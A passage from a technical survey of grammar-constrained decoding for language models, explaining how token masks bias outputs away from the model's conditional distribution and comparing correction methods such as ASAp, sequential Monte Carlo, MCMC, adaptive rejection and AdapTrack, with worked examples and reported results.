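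In the "a" and "ba" example, where the bound is 2.30, the gap cannot exceed 0.62, whatever the probabilities of the two letters. The bound also ignores how likely each token is. At an ordinary step, one permitted token may have a future validity a billion times lower than the best one, which makes the bound 20.7 nats. But if the model picks that token only one time in a million, it adds almost nothing to the gap. The exact formula accounts for this, but it requires the future validities, which are usually intractable to compute.

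### A prompt that the grammar overrides

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) reported an early sign of trouble with grammars. In two of its tasks, extracting facts from text and parsing sentences, the top-ranked output under the grammar was consistently an empty string, whatever the size of the model. The second-ranked output had content. The paper's hypothesis was a "likelihood misalignment" between the grammar and the model, which had learned to write human language and for which the required structure may have been unnatural. The mask may not be the cause, because an empty output consists of the end token alone. A model that gives the required format low probability may give that token more probability than any full answer, in which case the empty output is also more likely under the conditional distribution.

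Park and colleagues were the first to show clearly that the mask itself shifts the distribution, and they named the task of sampling from the conditional distribution "grammar-aligned decoding". They illustrate the shift with the binary-string grammar from the previous section. The share of Mixtral-8x7B's outputs that end in 1, as the prompt asks, falls from about 90% without the mask to about 30% with it. This is roughly the result we would expect if the model started with 0 two times out of three and so ended up writing 00000.

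*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the same grammar for a model that chooses every digit by a fair coin toss. There are 17 valid strings, namely 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. All are equally probable in P, so each has a conditional probability of 1/17. The mask gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Its mask weight is 1/16, because the model would have written a 1 half the time at each of the last four positions, while every other valid string has a mask weight of 1. The formula gives a gap of 0.75 nats, which is larger than the 0.63 nats that the constraint itself makes unavoidable, even though more than half of the model's unconstrained strings are valid.

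### How ASAp works

Park and colleagues designed an algorithm called adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp) to correct the bias. It follows the exact next-token rule from the previous section, but replaces the unknown future validities with estimates that improve as it draws more outputs.

1. Give every beginning that could still lead to a valid output an estimated future validity of 1, and every other beginning an estimate of 0.
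2. Write an output token by token, choosing each token with probability proportional to the model's probability for it times the estimate for the text that would result.
3. When the output is complete, go back along it from the last token to the first. At each point, replace the estimate with the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the token's probability times the estimate after it. Forbidden tokens add nothing to this sum, and permitted tokens that the sampler has never tried add their full probability.
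4. Keep the new estimates and return to step 2 for the next output.

The estimates for permitted tokens all start at 1, so the first output is an ordinary masked sample. Each later output removes from the estimates some of the probability that the model assigns to invalid text, so they only fall, and they never fall below the true future validities.

In the "a" and "ba" example, the algorithm needs to see both outputs once to become exact.

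| Outputs seen so far | Estimate after a | Estimate after b | Chance that the next output is "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "a" only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| "ba" only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.993 |
| both | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9375 |

The correct probability is 0.9375, so the second row is much worse than plain masking. Once the sampler has seen "a", its estimated chance of success is low for that branch but still 1 for the untried branch. The gap from the conditional distribution rises from 0.47 to 2.03 nats. The sampler will probably write "ba" next, and its estimates will show that b is the worse choice only after that.

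In a real grammar, which has a vast number of branches, this preference for untried branches can last a long time. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates still converge to the true future validities with probability one. The estimates converge because the estimate for a usable beginning never drops below its true value, which is positive. Every valid output therefore keeps at least some fixed chance of appearing, and the sampler eventually visits every branch that matters. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The estimates also apply to only one prompt and one grammar, so they start again from 1 for each new request.

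### The tests on Mistral-7B

Park and colleagues compared ASAp with plain masking on three kinds of problem, using the model Mistral-7B. In 15 string problems, the model had to write a small program from examples, such as one that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.". In 15 bit-vector problems, it had to find an expression over four-bit numbers that satisfies a logical condition. In six parsing problems, it had to give the grammatical structure of an English sentence as nested brackets. The prompts contained three solved examples for the programming problems and eight for the parsing ones. The researchers drew 2,000 outputs per problem with each method, at settings that leave the model's own probabilities unchanged.

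Measuring the distance from the conditional distribution is difficult because nobody knows P(valid) for these grammars. Park and colleagues instead measured the divergence of the samples from P. As the split above shows, this differs from the intended quantity only by log(1 / P(valid)), which is the same for both methods on a given problem. The methods can therefore be compared fairly on the same problem, but scores on different problems are not comparable, and even a perfect sampler does not score zero.

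The calculation also uses the observed frequencies in a window of 500 samples rather than the sampler's true probabilities. If a model had a million equally likely outputs, all valid, an exact sampler would almost always produce 500 different outputs. Each would have an observed frequency of 1/500 but a true probability of one in a million, so the measured divergence would be about 7.6 nats instead of zero. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) use a similar estimate in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* and also warn that it can be above zero for exact samplers.

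On a string problem that combines parts of names, ASAp's divergence fell quickly towards its target while plain masking's did not change. On another that extracts initials, ASAp improved slowly and plain masking had the lower divergence throughout, although both were far from the conditional distribution by another measure. Park and colleagues explain that masking happened to favour the most likely output.

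A sampler that is stuck on one output can score well because the divergence they used, KL(sampler‖conditional), averages only over the outputs the sampler produces. Suppose the conditional distribution gives one output a probability of 0.8 and each of 100 others 0.002. A sampler that always returns the top output has a divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. A sampler that returns the top output 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the others scores worse, at 0.38, although it can produce every output. In the opposite direction, KL(conditional‖sampler), the stuck sampler's divergence is infinite and the other's is 0.33. The window of 500 samples adds to the effect, because variety beyond 500 different outputs can't improve a sampler's score.

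The other measure was an average over the samples, apparently of the probability the model gives each output. Park and colleagues compared each method's average after 2,000 samples with the value expected under the conditional distribution, and summed the squared errors over the problems. The typical errors below are root-mean-square errors.

| Problems | Squared error, masking | Squared error, ASAp | Typical error, masking | Typical error, ASAp |
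|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 string | 2.259 | 1.242 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 15 bit-vector | 1.852 | 0.802 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 6 parsing | 0.109 | 0.159 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

ASAp has roughly half the squared error of masking on the programming problems, but after 2,000 samples its typical error is still between 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Masking had slightly lower error on the parsing problems, though Park and colleagues acknowledge that six problems are too few to support a conclusion. Two samplers can also match on one average and still differ in which outputs they produce.

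A model that has learned the format should need less correction, so Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on bit-vector and parsing problems and repeated the comparison. On two held-out bit-vector problems, the squared error was 0.677 for masking and 0.051 for ASAp. On four parsing problems, it was 0.278 for masking and 0.201 for ASAp. Fine-tuning did not remove the gap on these six problems, and ASAp converged no faster than before.

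ASAp had a mixed effect on correctness. On the name-combining problem, where it converged quickly, 1,588 of its 2,000 programs were correct, compared with 12 under plain masking. The model evidently assigned a correct program more probability than the other valid ones, but masking had made that program very unlikely. On the initials problem, ASAp produced 69 correct programs, compared with 363 under masking.

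The two methods solved nearly the same problems, if one correct sample counts as a solution. Park and colleagues list eight bit-vector problems, of which seven were solved by at least one method. ASAp produced more correct samples on six of those seven, with an average gain of 38%. On the string problems that both methods solved, masking produced more correct samples on eight and ASAp on four. Park and colleagues report an average shortfall of 73% for ASAp on these problems, but the counts they list give a geometric mean shortfall of 14%, or 45% without the 1,588-to-12 result.

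These counts do not show whether exact conditioning would help or hurt accuracy on the string problems, because ASAp was often still far from the conditional distribution. Park and colleagues say slow convergence is the main limitation of their work, and report that on some problems the divergence had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

### How later work has judged ASAp

Later researchers agree that masking distorts the model's distribution but have looked for a better correction than ASAp. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), which three of ASAp's designers co-wrote, repeated the three sets of problems with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. It compared plain masking and ASAp with a new sampler, which a later section describes. After ten steps, the most effective version of the new sampler had a divergence 5.1 times lower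 than masking's and 8.7 times lower than ASAp's, so ASAp did worse than plain masking. The ratios mean little because each score includes the constant log(1 / P(valid)), but the order of the methods is informative. That order fits the worked example above, where the first correction makes the sampler worse.

The same thing happened on a larger task, writing test scripts for the database engine SQLite. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs were valid, and 100 samples from ASAp were further from the conditional distribution than 100 from plain masking. But when Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues gave the scripts to a fuzzer, a program that mutates inputs to search for bugs, it covered 29.9% of SQLite's code branches starting from ASAp's scripts, compared with 28.3% from the masked ones. ASAp's preference for continuations it has not yet tried is a flaw when samples should follow the model's distribution,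 but it may help when the aim is variety.

Parys and colleagues trace ASAp's distortion to the way it draws each output. It always applies the mask, so every attempt ends in a valid output, even when the model would have produced an invalid one without the mask. An algorithm could use the same estimates and remain exact by discarding invalid attempts and starting again. Melcer and colleagues describe ASAp as if it worked this way, as rejection sampling that keeps a record of failed attempts. In their three-letter experiment, the method they call ASAp has a divergence of at most 0.0014 nats, which is no more than ordinary sampling noise. This algorithm differs from the one Park and colleagues tested and requires a different amount of computation. With only two valid sequences, it needed 5.7 model evaluations per letter of output, while masking needed 1.8.

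In 2026, Özgü and colleagues returned to Mistral-7B and 14 of the bit-vector grammars, using a measure that avoids some of the earlier problems. They drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, kept the valid ones, and computed each output's exact probability under the model and under each sampler. From these they estimated KL(conditional‖sampler), which is high when a sampler gives too little probability to outputs that are likely under the model. ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples because it is slow, was further from the conditional distribution than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. Its divergence averaged 0.35 nats, compared with 0.16 for masking, and it took 16.6 seconds per output instead of 3.0. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output.

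This result comes from at most 100 samples, a twentieth of what Park and colleagues used, so it does not contradict their finding that ASAp eventually gets closer. But it means anyone who needs one output, or a few dozen, is better off with the plain mask.

In the same measurements, the gap from plain masking ranged from 0.006 to 0.52 nats across the 14 real grammars, so on some the mask was almost exact and on others it clearly changed which outputs were likely. These figures may be too low, because Özgü and colleagues compare the distributions only on outputs that appeared among the model's own valid samples, and rescale both to sum to one there. If masking puts much of the probability on outputs that the model hardly ever writes, such as 00000 in the binary example, that probability can drop out of the comparison. They found that a small set of valid samples can hide gaps in this way,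 and that ASAp's measured divergence kept rising as the set grew.

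## Samplers that come closer to the conditional distribution

ASAp gradually estimates future validity from its own outputs, which is too slow for anyone who needs only a few samples. Later samplers start from the same formulas but correct for masking sooner, by weighing masked outputs against each other, rewriting part of an output, or estimating future validity before generation begins.

### Weighting masked outputs

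The masked probability of an output is P divided by its mask weight W, so multiplying by W gives back P. Importance sampling uses this by drawing several masked outputs and picking one with probability proportional to its W.

Suppose the program draws 1,000 masked outputs in the "a" and "ba" example. About 600 are "a", each with weight 0.1, and about 400 are "ba", each with weight 0.01. The total weights are 60 and 4, so "a" has 60/64 = 0.9375 of the weight and "ba" has 0.0625, which are the conditional probabilities.

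The weights take almost no extra computation, because the software already computes each permitted mass when it rescales. Most of the added computation comes from drawing several outputs for each one returned. A small group of outputs also corrects only part of the error. A single masked output is "a" 60% of the time. Picking by weight from two outputs raises this to 79.6%, and picking from ten raises it to 92.7%.

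Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, cite a theorem that the number of outputs needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the conditional distribution from the masked one. In the "a" and "ba" example, this divergence is 0.30 nats, and e^0.30 is only 1.35. In the previous section's example, only one masked output in 1,000 takes the rare route, which has nearly all the conditional probability. The divergence there is 6.9 nats, so by the theorem a good approximation needs about 1,000 outputs, which is also how many it takes to see the rare route once. The largest gap that Özgü and colleagues measured on their bit-vector grammars was 0.52 nats, so a handful of outputs should be enough there.

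### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo compares outputs while they are still being generated, whereas importance sampling finishes every output first, even one that went wrong at the tenth token. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied sequential Monte Carlo to language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models Using Probabilistic Programs*, and Loula and colleagues build on their system. The sampler keeps a group of partial outputs, called particles, and repeats three steps.

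1. Extend each particle by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the permitted mass at that step.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new group of the same size from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and give all the new particles equal weights.

Step 3 drops particles with low weights and copies those with high weights. The copies can then continue differently. Without this step, the method reduces to importance sampling.

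Resampling doesn't help with the choice between the letters in the "a" and "ba" example, because both letters have a permitted mass of 1 at that point and the evidence against b appears one token later. Resampling saves work when a long output remains to be written after such evidence appears. It can also drop a particle too early, because a particle that has just passed a step with a low permitted mass has a lower weight than one that is about to reach the same step. For Python programs, Loula and colleagues compare particles after each complete line instead of each token, so that the particles are at more similar points in the program.

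The weights can also include checks that are too slow for a mask, which has to test every token in the vocabulary. One such check runs the unfinished program on a test case and looks for errors. A pass-or-fail check like this narrows the constraint, so the sampler targets a different conditional distribution from the one the grammar alone defines.

Loula and colleagues estimated the distance from this narrower target on one representative problem from each of four tasks, using 100 runs of each method. On all four, samples drawn without the correction for permitted masses were significantly further from the target. Resampling brought the samples closer on two tasks and made no significant difference on the others. With resampling, the full method was at least as accurate on three of the four tasks as importance sampling with ten times as many particles. Resampling takes negligible time, and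 the slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model still has to extend every particle.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from one masked output and revise it repeatedly. At each step, the sampler keeps some opening part of the current output, regenerates the rest with the mask, then either accepts the new output or keeps the old one. The Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule compares how probable the two outputs are under P and corrects for how likely the sampler is to propose each from the other. P(valid) appears in both conditional probabilities and cancels, so the sampler doesn't have to compute it.

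The rule is simplest in the version called Restart, which regenerates the whole output every time. The chance of accepting a new output is then

W(new) / W(old), or 1 if the ratio is larger than 1.

If the current output is "a" and the proposal is "ba", the sampler accepts with probability 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. It always accepts a move from "ba" to "a". The probability of "a" therefore rises quickly towards 0.9375.

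| Revisions | Probability of "a" |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain masking) | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 0.894 |
| 3 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.935 |

Every intermediate output is valid. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the conditional distribution never rises as the number of revisions grows and falls to zero in the limit, while ASAp has no such guarantee. The proof requires only that the sampler sometimes regenerates from the beginning.

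Two other versions usually keep part of the output. Uniform cuts at a random position, and Priority is more likely to cut where the model was uncertain about the next token. After ten revisions on the string, bit-vector and parsing problems, Restart had the lowest divergence of the three, although it keeps nothing from the output it replaces. This is probably because the serious mistake is often an early token, such as the b in "ba", and the other two versions seldom change it because they usually keep the opening.

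Restart with ten revisions generates 11 masked outputs to return one. In a small timing comparison by Özgü and colleagues, Markov chain Monte Carlo took between 2.4 and 20 times as long per valid output as the parser-based method described below.

The main practical test is the fuzzing task from the previous section. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues gave the fuzzer 100 inputs from each sampler and ran it for an hour, five times. With SQLite scripts from Priority after ten revisions, the fuzzer covered 33.7% of the code branches, compared with 28.3% for masked scripts. For an XML library, coverage was 12.8% with Priority and 10.7% with masking. After only two revisions, coverage was about the same as with masking.

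These gains do not correspond closely to fidelity. Among the three versions, those further from the conditional distribution had higher coverage, though the differences were small. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that Priority is better at exploring variants of the same script. The comparison also fixed the number of inputs, not the computation used to generate them, so plain masking could have produced several times as many scripts with the same computation.

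### Adaptive rejection

Rejection sampling draws from the exact conditional distribution, but it can generate the same invalid prefixes repeatedly. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling, introduced by Parys and colleagues, records these prefixes and removes their probability from later attempts.

In the "a" and "ba" example, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.064. After the sampler rules out strings that begin with "aa", which had a total probability of 0.54, the success rate rises to 0.064 / 0.46, or 0.139. After it also rules out "bb", every attempt succeeds. Throughout, an accepted output is 15 times as likely to be "a" as "ba", because the sampler removes only invalid text and never rescales one branch separately from another.

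The drawback of this method is its unpredictable running time. On bit-vector and SQL tasks, Özgü and colleagues found that it rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts and took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as their own method to return its first valid output.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) applies rejection to single tokens. Its method draws a token from the unmasked probabilities and checks only that token. If the constraint forbids it, the method excludes it and draws again. This avoids checking the whole vocabulary, but the accepted token has the same probability as under a mask, so the distortion remains. The method therefore also estimates the total probability of the permitted tokens, and sequential Monte Carlo uses this estimate as a weight.

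### Estimating future validity in advance

The samplers so far identify failing branches during generation. If a program had good estimates of future validity beforehand, it could apply the exact next-token rule directly and draw one output at a time.

Dang and colleagues get such estimates from a surrogate, a hidden Markov model like the one that Zhang and colleagues used. They train the surrogate, which has up to 16,384 states, on two million outputs from the language model. They then express the constraint as a finite-state machine and multiply it by the surrogate. This lets them work backwards from the token limit and add up, for each combination of states, the surrogate's probability for all valid endings.

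At each step, their sampler blends the two models. A token's probability is proportional to

(language model's probability)^w × (surrogate's probability, given a valid ending)^(1 − w),

where w, a number they tune, sets how much the language model counts. The surrogate is only an approximation, so sequential Monte Carlo corrects the remaining error with weights.

Drawing the two million outputs takes about two hours on one H100 GPU, and training the surrogate takes between 12 minutes and three hours. Generation is 3.1 times slower than without a constraint when the surrogate has 1,024 states, and 10.2 times slower when it has 16,384. Dang and colleagues used the accuracy of rejection sampling as the reference, and their sampler approached it with fewer particles than ordinary masking did. They did not measure KL divergence.

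Özgü and colleagues avoid the second language model. Masking software already uses a parser to track its position in the grammar and a lexer to track its position within an unfinished word. For example, if a model is writing the operator `bvand` and has produced only `bv`, the parser's state has not changed because the operator is incomplete, but the lexer's state shows that only `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` remain possible.

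To estimate future validity from these states, Özgü and colleagues draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and label every token according to whether the whole output was valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict that label from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. During generation, the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by the model's estimate and rescales the results.

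On the 14 bit-vector grammars, the logistic regression version reduced the average divergence from the conditional distribution to 0.038 nats, compared with 0.165 under masking. It was at least as close as masking on 12 of the grammars. Generating an output took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for masking, probably because the correction steers away from branches that force long endings. A version that used only the candidate token averaged 0.129 nats, so most of the improvement came from the parser and lexer states.

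On four SQL queries, the same logistic regression came closer to the conditional distribution than masking did on three. On the fourth, which had to combine two tables, the divergence rose from 0.251 to 0.375. The parser's state describes the grammar and not the content, so two partial outputs can share a state even when the model would continue them very differently. The training data also has to contain valid outputs. Only 2 in 500 unconstrained outputs were valid for the SQLite scripts, so 1,000 outputs would include about four valid ones.

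Training can also change the language model itself. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model for good masked outputs, but this replaces P and therefore also the conditional distribution that the other methods aim for.

### Backtracking

AdapTrack, the method of Li and colleagues, goes back and changes earlier tokens when later ones turn out to be forbidden. It keeps the same kind of estimates as ASAp but applies a new estimate to the output in progress, whereas ASAp uses it only for the next output.

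Whenever an estimate falls, AdapTrack recomputes the probability of each token it has already chosen. If a token's probability has dropped from p to p′, the sampler keeps it with probability p′/p and otherwise switches to an alternative. In the PyTorch case, the probability of starting with `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the sampler keeps that token about 0.9% of the time. Otherwise it starts again with another token, such as the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

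The "a" and "ba" example shows how the corrections combine. Suppose the sampler first picks a, then lowers its estimate for a to 0.1 because the model would have stopped there only 10% of the time. The estimate for b is still 1, so the probability of a falls from 0.6 to 0.13, and the sampler usually switches to b. The estimate for b then drops to 0.01, and the sampler switches back 93% of the time. Adding up all the possible paths, including those that begin with b, gives "a" a probability of exactly 0.9375 on the first output, compared with 0.6 for ASAp.

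Li and colleagues prove that the sampler preserves the relative probabilities of the outputs it has explored. They also repeated the experiments of Park and colleagues on Mistral-7B, with 2,000 samples per problem. AdapTrack's average divergence was lower than masking's by 2.1 on the string problems, 3.0 on the parsing problems and 0.1 on the bit-vector problems. The unknown constant in the scores cancels in these differences, but a sampler with little variety can still do well on this measure. The small difference on bit-vector problems fits the small gaps that Özgü and colleagues found on those problems.

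Backtracking needs more calls to the language model than masking does. In tests on completing function names, AdapTrack made about 20% more calls when the model's usual choice was permitted, and up to about 60% more when it was often forbidden. Limiting backtracking to eight tokens kept nearly all the benefit.

### When exact conditioning is computable

Exact conditioning is feasible within each step of a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a text of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, rather than from left to right. At each step, it predicts all the blanks at once, treating them as independent. It then keeps some of the predicted tokens, blanks out the rest, and predicts again.

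An ordinary mask doesn't work here because each position is filled independently. If valid texts include "1." and ".1", a dot is acceptable in either position, but independent choices can produce "..". Independence also makes the exact calculation feasible. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) combines the independent predictions with a finite-state machine and sums over all valid texts by working backwards through the machine's states.

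Their calculation can be followed on the earlier example of three binary digits that must include exactly one 1. The machine only has to remember whether a 1 has already appeared. With two digits left and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of a valid ending is 0.5 if no 1 has appeared and 0.25 if one has. The first digit is therefore 1 with probability

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3,

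which is the exact conditional probability. Token-by-token masking gave 1/2.

The result is exact only within one step. The finished text depends on a series of predictions, and Dang and Ermon note that conditioning the overall distribution exactly is intractable. The machine must also be deterministic, meaning that each valid text follows a single path through it. Otherwise the method gives extra weight to texts with several paths, as it does with the SQL machine they use.

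The calculation itself takes little compute, but doing it one position at a time more than doubled the generation time on 200 function-calling examples. A version that recursively splits the text into halves can process many positions in parallel and added only 4%.

### Do more faithful samples give better answers?

A sampler can improve task results for reasons unrelated to how closely it matches the conditional distribution. It may enforce an additional rule, finish outputs that would otherwise run out of tokens, or generate more candidates. A comparison isolates the effect of a closer match only if it holds these factors fixed.

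Loula and colleagues come close to such a test on a task where Llama 3.1 8B turns questions into SQL queries. They measured accuracy with and without weighting by W, and with and without an extra check that each column belongs to the right table.

| Constraint | Masked outputs, unweighted | Masked outputs, weighted by W |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | 55.9% | 59.7% |
| Grammar and column check | 58.1% | 61.8% |

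Weighting raises accuracy by nearly four points in both rows, and the extra check raises it by about two in both columns. But the weighted figures use ten outputs per question, while the unweighted accuracy needs only one masked output. To equalize computation, a fair test would compare weighting with a majority vote among ten masked outputs.

Weighting helped less on the other tasks with a grammar. When the model wrote chemical formulas, weighting raised the average drug-likeness score from 0.189 to 0.228 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it translated a description of a goal into a planning language, accuracy was 8.6% without weights and 8.3% with them. The model rarely produced the right goal, so matching its conditional distribution more closely could not help much.

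The weights were a much better guide to correctness in SQL than in planning. Loula and colleagues grouped outputs with the same meaning and added up their weights. The correlation between a group's share of the weight and its score was 0.81 for SQL and 0.14 for the planning goals. Part of the correlation reflects agreement among outputs rather than the correction for masking. In a Python task with no grammar, where W is 1 for every output, the same calculation still gave a correlation of 0.22.

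The largest gains from fidelity come from AdapTrack. Li and colleagues took 419 functions that have a short name in version 1 of the TensorFlow library and a longer one in version 2. They asked models to complete a call without revealing the version, then permitted only version 2 names. The model's first choice was therefore usually forbidden, but the correct longer name was often its next choice. The table gives the share of functions for which at least one of several samples was exactly right.

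| Model | Masking, 3 samples | Masking, 10 samples | AdapTrack, 3 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 31.8% | 50.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 25.3% | 45.9% | 56.6% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 21.5% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 38.4% | 57.0% | 68.2% |

Both methods use the same constraint, and three AdapTrack samples require about half as many model calls as ten masked ones, so neither an extra rule nor extra computation can explain the difference. Li and colleagues designed the test to provoke the problem, but they also found it in 1,000 real GitHub files that call the same functions. On those files, three AdapTrack samples from Qwen2.5 Coder included the right call 53.9% of the time, compared with 41.9% for three masked samples and 47.6% for five.

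The benefit was much smaller on general programming. With a mask that enforces correct types, Qwen2.5 Coder solved 70.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, within three masked samples. AdapTrack raised this to 72.2%, while two more masked samples raised it to 79.0%. Someone who can run tests to pick out the correct program would therefore gain more here from extra masked samples than from AdapTrack.

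Some accuracy gains that seem to come from fidelity to the conditional distribution come instead from finishing more outputs. In Dang and colleagues' JSON function-calling test, sequential Monte Carlo with 16 particles was right 69.7% of the time with an ordinary mask and 71.6% with the largest surrogate. But 4.6% of the ordinary mask's outputs were invalid, mostly because they ran out of room, and all of these counted as wrong. Among its valid outputs, 73.1% were right, so validity alone could account for the whole difference. Their SQL results are similar. With eight particles, accuracy was 67.2% with the ordinary mask, 69.0% with a mask that leaves room to finish, and 69.1% when the surrogate was added to that second mask. Adding the surrogate raised accuracy by about one percentage point with four particles and lowered it with a single particle.

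Most of the gain Dang and Ermon got with diffusion models also came from producing more valid outputs. On one set of JSON function calls, Dream-7B was right 22.3% of the time without the constraint and 69.0% with it. Only 31.2% of the unconstrained outputs were valid, but 71.5% of those were right. The constrained model was therefore about as accurate as the unconstrained model was on its valid outputs, although those may have been answers to easier questions.

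A constraint can also contain part of the answer. In another of Dang and Ermon's tasks, the model must write a sum that reaches a target number, and the constraint accepts only correct arithmetic that ends in the target. This guarantees a correct answer, so accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100%. In Loula and colleagues' planning task, the extra check simulates a known correct plan and rejects goals that the plan does not achieve. The full method reached 41.9%, although weighting the grammar-constrained outputs had not helped.

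*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues, 2026) combines extra checks with extra computation. The system writes practice dialogue for people learning English and must include a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". A model with 0.5 billion parameters included the construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight. This score measures almost the same thing as the check that guides the sampler, so it doesn't test whether the dialogue is better in other ways. In a harder version with up to six constructions, increasing the number of particles from one to 32 raised the share of constructions included from 49.2% to 78.1%, while the average rating for appropriateness fell from 4.12 to 3.94.

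McCurdy and colleagues also return the particle with the highest weight, whereas a sampler of the conditional distribution would pick one with probability proportional to its weight. In the "a" and "ba" example, taking the highest weight among ten masked outputs returns "a" 99.99% of the time, instead of the correct 93.75%. Using more particles with this rule moves the output distribution further from the conditional distribution, even if the answers are better.

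## Constraints on text enforced on tokens

A grammar or schema defines which texts are valid, but a mask enforces it by permitting or forbidding tokens. A model can usually write the same text with many sequences of tokens, so the mask also restricts which of those sequences the model may use for a valid text, sometimes in ways the mask's designer did not intend.

### One text, many spellings

Most language models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding. The tokeniser splits a text into individual bytes, then merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges until no more apply. Each text therefore gets exactly one sequence of tokens, its canonical tokenisation. Developers encode the training text this way, so the training data contains only canonical tokenisations.

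The model can still produce other spellings, because its vocabulary also contains shorter pieces and softmax gives every token a positive probability. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 spellings of "Hello, world" for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and find that the canonical one has most of the probability.

How the text so far is split into tokens affects what the model predicts next. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model the text "natural language processin", which ends in the tokens `process` and `in`. The model gave the letter `g` a probability of only 0.002. In its training data, "processing" was a single token, so `process` followed by `in` is evidence that the word is not "processing".

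### Tokens that cross a boundary

Constrained outputs get odd spellings like this when the mask forbids tokens whose text the constraint allows. A grammar combines small units called terminals, such as a bracket, a number or a quoted string. Many tokens span more than one terminal, such as one that joins a space to a quotation mark. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) calls these bridge tokens. A simple mask permits only tokens that fit inside one terminal, so it forbids bridge tokens even where the text would be valid.

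In one example, a model describes a person as a JSON object. Without a mask, it opens the first field with a bridge token made of whitespace and a quotation mark. The simple mask forbids that token, so the model outputs a tab instead and then keeps putting tabs around the punctuation. Both objects are valid JSON, but with the mask the person's age is 35 instead of 32, and the third field gives an occupation instead of a gender.

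*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives a small example in which forbidding bridge tokens reverses a model's preference. The model has to call one of two functions, and each call can be spelled in two ways.

| Text | Tokens | Probability | Has a bridge token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | `fo`, `o(1`, `2`, `3)` | 0.4 | yes |
| bar(456) | `bar`, `(`, `456`, `)` | 0.3 | no |
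| foo(123) | `foo`, `(`, `123`, `)` | 0.2 | no |
| bar(456) | `ba`, `r(4`, `5`, `6)` | 0.1 | yes |

Summed over all spellings, `foo(123)` has probability 0.6 and `bar(456)` has 0.4. Without bridge tokens, only 0.2 and 0.3 remain, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6, so `bar(456)` becomes more likely. The samplers in the previous section cannot correct this, because they reweight the outputs a mask allows, and this mask excludes the spellings that use bridge tokens.

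### Conditioning on text or on one spelling

The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. Conditioning on the text being valid therefore means keeping every token sequence that spells a valid text and rescaling their probabilities by a single factor. A mask approximates this distribution if it permits every token that could still lead to a valid text, regardless of how the model has split the text into tokens so far.

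Koo and colleagues build such a mask from a finite-state machine that reads valid text character by character. In effect, they run each token's characters through the machine from each state and, if the machine can read them all, add a direct step for that token to the state it reaches. The resulting machine accepts exactly the token sequences that spell valid text, including those with bridge tokens. A similar construction works for grammars with nested brackets.

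A mask can instead permit only the canonical tokenisation of each valid text, which approximates conditioning on one spelling per text. The two targets differ when the canonical tokenisation's share of a text's probability varies between texts. If that share is 90% for one text and 45% for another, dropping the other spellings doubles the odds of the first text relative to the second. A mask that forbids bridge tokens approximates neither target, because canonical tokenisations often contain them.

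Permitting every tokenisation of the allowed text sets the right target distribution, but it can move an ordinary mask's output further from that target. Suppose a model must label a review "positive" or "negative". It assigns probability 0.3 to the token `positive`, 0.2 to `negative` and 0.5 to `ne`, which it almost always continues to "neutral". A mask that permits every tokenisation allows `ne`, because "negative" can also start with that token, and then forces the rest of the word. The output is "negative" 70% of the time, although the model's probability of "negative", given that it produces one of the two labels, is about 40%. A mask that permits only canonical tokenisations forbids `ne` and outputs "negative" 40% of the time.

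### How much probability the other spellings have

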